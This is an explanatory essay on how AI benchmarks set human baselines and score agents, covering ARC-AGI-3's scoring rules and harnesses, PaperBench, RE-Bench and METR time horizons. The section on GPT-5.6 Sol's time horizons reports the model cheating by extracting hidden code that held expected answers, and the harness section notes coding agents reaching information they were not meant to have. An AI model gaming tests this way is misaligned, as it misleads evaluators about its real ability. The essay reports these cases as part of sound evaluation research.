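*ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of 200 analogy tasks, reports two human baselines from the same six participants. Their average accuracy was 69%, but for 96% of the tasks, at least two participants answered correctly. Both figures count answers with typing errors as correct. One of the tasks that fewer than two people solved involved Kepler's second law of planetary motion, which only one participant knew, so a different panel of six could easily have met the two-person threshold.

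ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in ARC Prize's series, also has a human score of 100% based on a two-person rule. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that some of its tasks have several parts, and that a person who got just one part right was counted as solving the task. Its author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the semi-private tasks.

### How RHAE turns actions into a score

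ARC-AGI-3's score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the agent with a human baseline on each level separately. For a level that the agent finishes,

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (h ÷ a)²

Here h is the human baseline and a is the agent's number of actions. An unfinished level scores 0. The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number. This score can't exceed the finished levels' share of the total weight. The benchmark score is the average of the game scores.

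Suppose an agent finishes the first four levels of a five-level game:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | (h ÷ a)² | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.56 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | – | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.84 and the weights add up to 15, so the game score is 38.9%. The limit for finishing four levels is 10 ÷ 15, or 66.7%, which does not affect this score. If the agent had also finished level 5 in 50 actions, its score would have risen to 72.3%. The public games have between six and ten levels, so the last level has a smaller share of the weight, between 18% and 29%.

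The Foundation squares the ratio because it thinks an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person shouldn't get half the credit. Without squaring, the agent in the example would score 49.3%. Because of the squaring, a score of 50% on a finished level means the agent used about 41% more actions than the baseline.

Squaring can also change which of two agents ranks higher. Suppose one agent uses 1.4 times as many actions as the baseline on each of two equally weighted levels, while another matches the baseline on one level and uses three times as many actions on the other. Without squaring, the first agent scores higher, 71% to 67%. With squaring, it scores lower, 51% to 56%. Squaring favours agents that do very well on some levels over agents that are slightly inefficient on all of them, though neither ranking is wrong.

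ARC Prize considers the effect of its action limit on agents' scores negligible, because a level that takes more than five times the baseline number of actions would earn less than 4%. But players must finish each level to reach the next one, so an agent stopped on level 3 also cannot score on the later levels, which carry more weight.

### Which cap is in force

The paper's equation caps the ratio before squaring it, as min(1.15, h ÷ a)², which would allow a level score of up to 1.32, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also gives a maximum level score of 1.15. Han and colleagues' formula for the official scorer applies the cap after squaring, and *OPINE-World* (2026) reports that the level scores on official scorecards agree with that formula. The level score is therefore capped at 1.15 after squaring, and an agent reaches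 the cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

The difference matters because a high score on one level can make up for a low score on another. An agent that scores 1.15 on each of the first four levels of a five-level game needs only 0.70 on the last one to get 100%, so it can use nearly 20% more actions than the baseline on that level. Under the paper's equation, it could use 68% more.

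Under the current rule, a score of 100% does not mean that an AI system matched or beat the human baseline on every level. The Foundation's post describes it that way, which was correct when the cap was 1.0.

### From the second-best player to the median

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, its human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. On 14 April, the ARC Prize Foundation replaced that baseline with the median player on each level and raised the cap from 1.0 to 1.15, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

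Luck was one reason for the change. On at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest route, so a baseline set by one of the best players might reflect a lucky guess. The old cap also meant that a player who was far ahead of the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%.

The "median" here is the upper median among people who finished the level. The Foundation ranks these people from fewest actions to most and takes the middle one, or whichever of the middle two took more actions if an even number finished. The table shows whose result becomes the baseline when ten people try a level.

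| People who finished the level | Baseline before April 2026 | Baseline since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2nd | 6th |
| 8 | 2nd | 5th |
| 5 | 2nd | 3rd |
| 4 | 2nd | 3rd |
| 3 | 2nd | 2nd |
| 2 | 2nd | 2nd |

The new rule makes a large difference on easy levels and none on levels that only two or three people finished. In five of the 25 public games, at most three people finished the last level, which has the most weight.

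Suppose five people finish a level in 30, 40, 50, 70 and 110 actions. An agent that takes 50 scores 64% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. ARC Prize reports that its two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point. Such a small increase is unsurprising for AI models, because they failed nearly every level at the time and an unfinished level scores 0 under either rule. An agent close to the human baseline could gain much more.

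On the same day, the Foundation reissued 15 of the public games. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) found that the total of these games' baselines rose 11.3%, from 9,215 actions to 10,253. Some of the increase may come from the new rule and some from changes to the games. An agent that took the same number of actions as before would score about 24% higher on a level whose baseline rose 11.3%, unless its score reached the cap. Scores on the public games from before and after the change therefore aren't comparable.

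The median is still uncertain when few people finish a level. The forum post *momom2's shortform* calls the baseline very noisy, and squaring the ratio of baseline actions to agent actions amplifies the noise. If the baseline is 60 actions, an agent that takes 80 scores 56%. If one more tester had raised the baseline to 72, the same agent would score 81%. ARC Prize doesn't publish a margin of error for the baselines.

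### Counting only the people who finished

People who don't finish a level have no effect on its baseline. Suppose ten people try a hard level and three finish it, in 40, 60 and 90 actions. The baseline is 60, but only two of the ten did that well, and the typical player didn't finish. The baseline therefore comes from a typical player on easy levels, where everyone finishes, and from someone well above average on hard ones.

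This selection makes the human results look stronger, so an agent that matches the baseline on a hard level has done better than most of the people who tried it. Leaving out the others is reasonable when measuring how efficiently a capable person solves the level, but the result shouldn't be taken to represent people in general.

Researchers who measure how long tasks take, including those at METR, also have to decide how to treat failed attempts. *Think Fast* (2026), which compares AI models with people by time, recruited participants through professional networks and recorded 733 attempts at problems. It used only the 495 correct attempts to estimate how long the problems take. If mainly fast people solve the hardest problems, this method underestimates how long those problems would take most people.

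Other features of the ARC-AGI-3 study probably make people look weaker. The only bonus was for finishing games, so people had no financial reason to use fewer actions. Pressing a key to see what happens takes a second, and someone with a time limit may prefer that to working out the answer first. ARC Prize doesn't ask its models to use fewer actions either, but some outside developers do. Han and colleagues' prompt, for example, told the agent to finish in as few actions as possible. Giving people the same instruction, and a bonus for following it, would show how much this affects their results.

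The Foundation takes the median separately for each level, so the baseline for a whole game combines medians that may come from different people, such as one person for level 2 and another for level 3. The baselines for the public games add up to 17,135 actions, but this sum of 183 separate medians doesn't measure how many actions a typical person would need to finish all the games.

### What the average tester would score

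People who match the baseline on every level score 100% by definition, but the average tester scores much lower. OpenAI estimated that average at 48% but didn't publish its calculation, and it had an interest in the result because a lower human score makes its models look better.

A rough check against the published results suggests that an average score of 48% over all 25 games is plausible. For five of the public games, the Foundation lists how many levels each of the ten players completed. If every player had matched the baseline on each level they finished, the average score for these games would have been 67%. The real average must be lower, because many finishers were slower than the baseline and the faster ones gained little from their speed. These five games also had a success rate of 56%, which was higher than for the rest. momom2 made a much rougher estimate of 40% to 80% from the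 paper's graphs.

The 48% score and the 42% success rate measure different things, although the numbers are close. Someone who gives up on a game can score higher than someone who finishes it. In a six-level game, for example, a person who matches the baseline on the first five levels and then gives up scores 71%, while a person who finishes all six but uses 50% more actions than the baseline on each scores 44%.

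Both figures also apply only to the public games. ARC Prize hasn't published the average human score on the semi-private ones. If people find those harder and finish fewer levels, the average there is probably below 48%.

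## Experiments that change only the agent's memory and tools

In ARC-AGI-3, changing an agent's harness can move its score from almost zero to almost 100%, while the human baselines stay the same. Anchor items can't correct for this, but researchers can measure the effect by running the same model on the same games in two harnesses. Any difference between the scores then comes from the harness or from luck.

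The result is easiest to interpret when the harnesses differ in only one way. If a new harness adds both a memory feature and a code interpreter, a single comparison gives only their combined effect. Separating the two effects takes four sets of runs: one with neither feature, one with each alone, and one with both. Published experiments on ARC-AGI-3 rarely include all four.

### OpenAI's test of two settings

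GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, and the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had already examined 160 replays to find the causes of such low scores. It found that models often noticed what an action did without working out the general rule. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, or finished a level without learning anything that helped on the next. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished level 1 in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did. It kept the same theory on level 2, where it no longer worked, and never recovered.

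ARC Prize attributed these failures to the models. OpenAI read the analysis, examined some of Sol's attempts and saw similar behaviour, with long deliberation before each action and little progress. But it traced much of the confusion to two features of the official harness:

- After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans and deductions behind them, so it had to work the game out again before each move.
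- Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages, so Sol lost its earlier moves as well.

A game can reach that limit quickly. One screen takes about 4,000 tokens as text, and Han and colleagues note that the harness sends up to seven screens per action when the game shows an animation. At that rate, the history holds only about six actions.

In July 2026, OpenAI published a test of Sol on the public games using its own version of the harness. This version kept Sol's private reasoning from one action to the next and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. Neither setting gives the model any information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on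 the official leaderboard had got past level 1.

The experiment doesn't show which setting mattered more, because OpenAI published scores only for runs with both settings and runs with neither. OpenAI says that with its reasoning retained, Sol thought less before each action and followed more coherent strategies, and that compaction then raised the score further while saving tokens. This suggests that OpenAI tried the settings one after the other. The effect of each setting may also depend on the other, because retained reasoning makes the history longer, and without compaction the harness would have to delete old messages sooner.

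OpenAI ran the test and had an interest in a higher score. The test also used only public games, which Sol may have seen in training. Prior exposure could have raised both scores, but it doesn't easily explain why one was nearly three times the other.

Even with the two settings, Sol scored slightly lower than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. Sol scored 38.3%, while Opus 5's official score was 40.7%, according to a calculation by Han and colleagues from ARC Prize's results for each game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Opus 5, but the 30.2% came from the semi-private games.

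### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize published a similar comparison with Astra on the semi-private games. It used six levels of reasoning effort, listed here in order of the Standard harness score:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
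| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

ARC Prize's test is stronger evidence than OpenAI's own, because it used games that OpenAI hadn't published or chosen, and the score rose by at least 35 points at every level. The harness also mattered more than the effort setting. TNW points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with effort set to "none" in the Provider Adapter harness than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

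Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with the setting at "none" as at "low". Luck and the harness's design may both have contributed. At "none", Astra may have done its thinking in the reply, which the harness kept. At "low", it may have done some of that thinking privately and lost it.

If this is right, the agent had little private reasoning to retain at the "none" setting, and most of the 61.5-point gain at that setting came from compaction or something else in the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize could check this by turning on one feature at a time.

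Each score comes from a single run, as is ARC Prize's policy. Other results suggest how much scores vary between runs. Han and colleagues ran Sol three times on the public games in their own harness and got 98.9%, 99.0% and 99.2%. On GameWorld, a set of browser games where Sol did less well, its success rate ranged from 60.6% to 64.7%. Differences of this size could account for much of the variation among Astra's six Provider Adapter scores, but they are far too small to explain the gap between the harnesses.

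### Why the two columns don't give a conversion

The six pairs of scores for the same model are a poor basis for converting Standard scores into Provider Adapter scores, because the Standard scores span 45 points and the Provider Adapter scores span only 3, all close to the maximum. Readers therefore can't reliably use these pairs to adjust the results of models tested in only one harness.

The second column also doesn't rise steadily with the first. The rank correlation is 0.72, but with only six pairs, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, more than one time in ten. A score of 98.4% in the Provider Adapter harness corresponds to both 38.6% and 59.3% in the Standard harness, so it can't be converted back to a single Standard score.

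Linear equating produces a formula anyway:

Provider Adapter score = 98.3 + 0.059 × (Standard score − 44.7)

The formula fits Astra's results but doesn't work for weaker models. It would convert Sol's 7.8% to about 96%, and a score of 0% to almost the same. Yet when OpenAI gave Sol the same two kinds of memory feature, it scored only 38.3% on the public games.

A usable conversion between scores in the two harnesses would need several models with middling scores in both. Even then, it might not apply to every company's models, because each company designs its own memory features. For models that score near the maximum, the number of actions would be more informative than the score. Opus 5 and Sol scored 100% and 99% in Han and colleagues' harness, but Opus 5 used 7,302 actions over the 25 public games and Sol used 9,126.

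### Comparing 99.9% with 7.8%

In the widely reported comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, both the model and the harness differ. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a difference of 55 points. Moving Astra to the Provider Adapter harness raised its score to 99.9%, which accounts for the other 37 points of the 92-point gap.

This doesn't mean that Astra is 55 points better in general. To compare the models with their providers' memory features, we would need Sol's semi-private score in the Provider Adapter harness, which ARC Prize's September post doesn't include. We can make a rough guess from OpenAI's test on the public games, where the memory features raised Sol's score by 25 points, or a factor of 2.88. Sol would reach about 33% if they added the same number of points here, or about 22% if they multiplied its score by the same factor. Astra would then be 67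 to 77 points ahead, a larger gap than in the Standard harness.

So Astra is much better than Sol at these games under either condition, but the faulty comparison overstates the difference. Astra's score is almost 13 times Sol's in that comparison, but 8 times Sol's when both use the same harness.

The 99.9% is also the best of six runs, which average 98.3%. Choosing the best run makes little difference here because all six scores are so high, but in the Standard harness the best run is 18 points above the average. According to TNW, the draft announcement OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, the same as ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, while the published version gave 99.99%.

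### Harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3

The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI developed for general use. Other developers have built harnesses specifically for ARC-AGI-3, and such a harness can in principle contain all the ability that the test is meant to measure. To demonstrate this, the ARC Prize Foundation released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made.

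Before launch, the Foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games. Duke University's harness let the model search its history by writing Python code, instead of reading the last few screens in full. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the model solved all three games with this harness in about as many actions as people. The Foundation then tried the harnesses on the rest of the public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a version of one game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

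The Foundation concludes that success on games a harness was built for doesn't carry over to new ones. Its example only partly supports this, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the harness was built around, so the 97.1% is a success on a new game. The results show that the harness's benefit varies widely between games, and that Opus 4.6 could play TR87 from the text it received once it had a better way to use its history.

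There is other evidence that Duke's approach works on unfamiliar games. ARC Prize (2026) awarded the first milestone prize in its ARC-AGI-3 competition to The Duck, a Tufa Labs system that ARC Prize describes as similar to Duke's. The Duck uses a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python. The competition uses the fully private games, so Tufa Labs couldn't have built the system around them.

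By the summer of 2026, several harnesses were scoring close to 100% on the public games:

- *Schema* (2026) reports results for four combinations of model and settings. The scores rose from between 1.2% and 20.2% in the official harness to between 86.1% and 99.2%.
- *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which describes a harness from the chip company NVIDIA, reports 85.1% for Sol with a two-hour limit, compared with the official 13.3%.
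- VISTA, the harness by Han and colleagues, raised Sol from 13.3% to 99.0% and Opus 5 from 40.7% to 100%. Opus 5 ran at a higher effort setting in VISTA than in the official test, so the harness may not deserve all the credit for its gain.

Most of these systems have the model write a program that imitates the game, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. The agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) works this way, and with GPT-5.5 it finished 15 of the 25 games and scored 58.1%. Its instructions contain nothing about particular games. But a coding agent can run commands on a computer, so it might find information it wasn't meant to have. The paper reports such leaks in earlier versions of the harness and explains how the current one closes them.

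Using public games also limits what these scores can show. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their models came out after the games and may have been trained on them. They recommend testing on unseen games, such as the private set.

### What each part of a harness adds

A purpose-built harness usually changes many things at once, so we can't tell from a rise from 13% to 99% which of them helped. *Schema* isolates the effect of general-purpose tools by also testing the models in two ordinary coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, which let them keep notes and run code. The Schema harness scored 34 to 41 points higher than these, so they must have scored between about 45% and 65%, well above the official harness. General-purpose tools therefore accounted for a large part of the improvement, and Schema's special design for the rest.

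*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* contains a cleaner test of memory. Given the same instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% on the public games with NVIDIA's memory system and 38.4% with only plain text files for its notes. With the memory system but simpler instructions, it scored 41.7%. In this test, the memory system added about 12 points and the better instructions added 8.5, but we would need to test a version with neither to tell whether the two gains depend on each other.

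Han and colleagues built VISTA up one step at a time, testing Sol on the public games after each step:

| Change to the harness | Sol's score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness, as ARC Prize ran it | 13.3% | – |
| Pictures instead of text grids | 47.3% | 34.0 |
| Limits raised to 2,000 actions and 48 hours per game | 51.7% | 4.3 |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.8% | 14.2 |
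| Two note files, and advice to build a model of the game | 70.1% | 4.2 |
| Every past screen stored, with a tool to look at any of them | 94.1% | 24.1 |
| A tool to read exact colour values | 99.0% | 4.9 |

The 34-point gain from pictures is the least certain effect, though it looks like the largest. The first two rows differ in more than pictures, because ARC Prize connected to Sol through OpenAI's developer interface and Han and colleagues used Codex. For this reason, Han and colleagues treat the official score as an outside reference. The remaining rows all used the same connection.

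In another test, Han and colleagues switched the finished VISTA harness from pictures back to text, and the score stayed about the same. They suggest that pictures had helped earlier by saving space, since a screen takes about 300 tokens as a picture and 4,000 as text. Once the model could look up any past screen, it no longer needed to fit so many into its context window. The benefit of a feature therefore depends on what else is in the harness, so adding the same parts in a different order would have produced different gains.

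The row with compaction comes closest to testing one of OpenAI's two settings separately. It suggests that compaction can make a substantial difference, but the step that added compaction also let the model take several actions within one conversation, which may have helped it keep track of its reasoning.

Raising the action and time limits added 4.3 points. ARC Prize considers the effect of its action limit negligible, but many of Sol's runs had hit one of the limits before finishing the game. Han and colleagues repeated only their main results, so luck could explain a gain this small.

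Giving an agent more memory doesn't always improve its score. Cutting VISTA's context window from 200,000 tokens to 100,000 lowered the score by only 0.4 points and roughly halved the number of tokens used. Expanding it to 780,000 more than tripled token use without improving the score. The score seems to have depended most on whether the model could retrieve a particular detail when it needed it.

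Scores also depend on the model when the harness stays the same. In VISTA, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 Flash scored 66.9%, compared with 99% for Sol. In NVIDIA's harness, GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% and Sol 85.1%.

### Which harness should count?

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness gives every model all the information needed to solve a game, and that the shared interface makes models from different companies comparable. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed under these conditions. *ARC-AGI-3* compares the official test to a person arriving at the testing centre without preparation, advice or tools. The paper argues that if an outside developer supplies a clever strategy, the score partly measures the developer's intelligence.

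OpenAI argues for testing models under the conditions in which they are trained and used. It trained Sol to reason privately before replying and to have that reasoning available later. A harness that deletes the reasoning creates a condition that users of ChatGPT and Codex don't encounter. OpenAI says the same problem occurred with another benchmark, whose generic harness dropped the reasoning and produced a surprisingly low score. Following its advice to use retained reasoning and compaction means using its newer developer interface, which it sells, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

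OpenAI makes a good point that identical software can put one model at a greater disadvantage than another. In the Standard harness, a model that reasons privately loses most of its reasoning, while one that writes its reasoning in its replies loses little. A ranking based on this harness therefore partly reflects how developers trained their models to think, even though every model gets the same interface.

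The Provider Adapter harness also has drawbacks. If an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each use their own company's memory features, the test compares two combinations of model and software. This suits a customer who will use a model with its company's software, but not a researcher who wants to know which model reasons better. ARC Prize also can't see the reasoning that the harness preserves for Astra, whereas anyone can read the notes that the model carried forward in the Standard harness.

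François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's case. In comments reported by The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that are available to all users and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He said that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept this if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

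This rule allows retained reasoning and compaction but not the harness that replays human moves. VISTA is harder to classify. Its instructions tell the model that it is playing a game, but they contain no strategies for particular games, and the same tools, with minimal changes, helped Sol on other benchmarks. For example, they raised its accuracy on two kinds of visual puzzle from BabyVision from 41% to 63%. Testing a harness on tasks it wasn't designed for is a reasonable way to find out how general it is.

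The boundary between model and harness may also move. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that companies will build the best general ideas from outside harnesses into their own products. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Outside researchers first used this technique on GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. If companies build in memory features the same way, a test of "the model alone" will include what testers now count as part of the harness.

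The Standard harness is better for comparing models through one simple interface, while the Provider Adapter harness is better for estimating what users can get from a model with its provider's memory features. The Provider Adapter harness is also closer to the human test conditions in one respect, because the human testers could also remember their earlier reasoning.

A developer could still try several conditions and publish only the best result. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW, call this "benchmaxxing". ARC Prize's decision to report results from both harnesses makes benchmaxxing harder if readers check the labels. Two scores on the same ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard chart may now come from different testing conditions.

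## Comparing people and agents at equal time and cost

Even in a single harness, an agent's score depends on how long it can work and how much it can spend. People's scores also depend on how long they have. The winner may therefore depend on which budget the tester chooses, even if both sides get the same one.

### Why the curves can cross

Suppose testers give people and an agent the same programming problem, marked out of 100, and record their scores as they work:

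| | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 30 | 38 | 44 | 48 | 50 |
| People | 5 | 15 | 35 | 55 | 70 |

The agent leads by 9 points with a four-hour limit, but people lead by 7 points with an eight-hour limit. If each side's score is plotted against the time limit, the two curves cross somewhere between four and eight hours.

Testers can also fix the score and compare how much each side spends to reach it. In a July note, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, writes this as

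x = s⁻¹(target score)

Here s gives the score for each amount of time or money spent, and x is the smallest amount that reaches the target. In the example, the agent reaches 30 points in one hour, while people need more than two. But people reach 50 points in less than eight hours, while the agent takes 16. The agent doesn't reach 60 points within the 16 hours. So the result can also depend on the choice of target.

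Another common practice is to report the score at which the curve levels off. This avoids stopping anyone too early, but it leaves out the cost of reaching that score, and METR points out that it doesn't work if the score never levels off. The people in the table, for example, are still improving after 16 hours.

### Studies at equal time

RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, was an early attempt to compare experts and agents over the same number of hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes its seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. One is to make a training program run faster, and another is to build a text-prediction model without division or exponentiation. People had eight hours per problem to get the best score they could and were allowed to use AI tools. The agents led at first but fell behind when both sides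 had more time.

OpenAI researchers found the same pattern on PaperBench, a test of reproducing the results of machine-learning papers from scratch. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's o1 model on four papers with eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. The researchers graded o1's work at five points between 1 and 36 hours. The model led early on, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours. On three of the papers, people scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

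Both the people and o1 were timed, but other conditions differed. Three people attempted each paper, and after a week the researchers let only the best of them continue. They used that person's score and hours, whereas o1's score was an average of three runs. This selection favours people, and the human hours leave out the work of the two who stopped. The participants also worked part-time over as much as four weeks, so they had days to think that were not counted in their hours.

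Agents don't always use all the time they have. With up to 12 hours per paper, o1 often stopped early and scored 13.2% on the full set of 20 papers. When the researchers removed its option to stop and told it to work piece by piece, it scored 24.4%.

Newer models soon did better on RE-Bench. Kwa and colleagues counted a run as successful if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. o1 succeeded in 7% of its runs and the later o3 in 40%. Both models are now old, so the early finding that people pull ahead after a few hours may not hold for current models.

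Checking this would require new human data. In July 2026, METR (2026) found that most of the good benchmarks for improving AI training methods had either no human baseline or a single human score, at 8 or 40 hours, which isn't enough to show where the human and agent curves cross.

### Eight short attempts or one long one

An agent with eight hours can make one long attempt or several short ones. If it has a 30% chance of success in each one-hour attempt, and the attempts are independent, all eight fail with a probability of 0.7⁸, or about 6%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

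1 − 0.7⁸ = 94%

However, this helps only if there is a way to identify a successful attempt. Someone who picks one of the eight at random still has a 30% chance of getting a correct solution.

An imperfect check falls in between. Suppose an automatic test accepts every correct solution but also 20% of wrong ones, and the agent submits the first solution that passes. Each attempt has a 30% chance of producing a correct solution that passes and a 14% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. The agent therefore submits a correct solution about 68% of the time, and more attempts hardly raise this figure because the agent stops as soon as anything passes.

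The attempts may also not be independent. A 30% success rate could mean that the agent always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven, so repeating them would not help. If the agent has a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, eight attempts raise its success rate to 50%, rather than the 94% expected if every attempt had an independent 30% chance.

Checking agents' work also takes time. Kwa and colleagues tried agents on problems in METR's own software and asked the staff who maintain the code to grade the results. The staff took 3.5 minutes per attempt on average, so checking eight attempts would take 28 minutes. They had fixed five of the six problems themselves in 20 minutes or less. On PaperBench, an expert may need tens of hours to grade a single attempt.

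*Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar problem in chip design. Agents can produce more candidate designs than engineers and their tools can check, so the number of accepted changes may fall even as candidates increase. Wang proposes measuring the time until a reviewer accepts a change, rather than the time until the agent produces one.

An agent can also make all eight attempts at once and finish in an hour. Testers then have to say whether they are comparing elapsed time, which is one hour, or total working time, which is eight hours. Eight people working separately could also make the eight attempts in an hour, but their employer would have to pay all of them.

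### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon uses human time differently, as a measure of how difficult a task is. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks, ran each agent about eight times on each one, and fitted a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

P = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))]

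P is the agent's chance of success, t is the typical time that people took, and β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is 50%. The equation resembles the two-parameter model in item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. One difference is that β is a property of the agent, whereas its counterpart in that model, discrimination, is a property of the item.

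For example, if h is one hour, β is 0.6 and the logarithms are base 2, the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on one-hour tasks, 65% on half-hour tasks and 35% on two-hour tasks. Its chance reaches 80% only on tasks that take people about 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in their data, where the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

A time horizon doesn't depend on how long the agent takes. An agent could finish one-hour tasks in five minutes or in three hours and have the same one-hour horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also says that the horizon isn't how long an agent can work on its own. People can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, as METR (2026) explained in January.

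### Whose time sets the difficulty

For the longer tasks, METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of relevant experience on average. METR staff did the tasks that take less than a minute. On most of the longer tasks, people earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others.

Only successful attempts count towards a task's difficulty, and on the longer tasks 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. If several people completed the same task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. METR says using ordinary averages would raise its task lengths by about 25%. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves.

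Leaving out failures probably makes difficult tasks look shorter than they are, as with the timings in *Think Fast*, which would understate the agents' horizons. But many failures may have had little to do with difficulty, because people could often earn more by giving up early and moving to another task.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the people, counting their failures as they would an agent's. It was only about 90 minutes, although people could be paid for up to eight hours per task. At the time, o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. Taken at face value, these figures would mean o3 had already passed skilled professionals, but Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because of how they paid people.

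Familiarity with the work makes an even larger difference. On the problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than expected from the maintainers' times. An agent with a one-hour horizon can therefore often do tasks that take a skilled newcomer an hour, but someone who knows the code might do the same tasks in a few minutes.

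### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The scoring rule can matter even more than the choice of people. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
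|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same tests of the same model. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three results robust.

Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Leaving those runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would be most informative about Sol's horizon, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Long tasks were already scarce, since only five of METR's 228 current tasks take people 16 hours or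 more, according to The Decoder.

METR reviewed recordings of people's work and left out attempts that used forbidden AI tools. So under its standard method, a person's cheating doesn't affect the task's measured difficulty, while an agent's cheating lowers the agent's time horizon.

### Comparing costs

Testers can also give both sides the same amount of money. On PaperBench, a 12-hour run of o1 on one paper cost about $400. Kwa and colleagues value an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, based on the average salary of a mid-level engineer at Google. At that rate, $400 pays for less than three hours of a person's work, and o1 was still ahead at that point. People overtook it after 24 hours, which would cost about $3,400. So o1 scores higher when both sides get $400, although people score higher when both get 36 hours.

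METR's agents cost far less than human experts would have. More than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth as much. Most models' scores had levelled off well before the token limit, so raising the limit alone would probably have achieved little. Kwa and colleagues suggest that agents could use the extra money better, for example by making several attempts and choosing the best.

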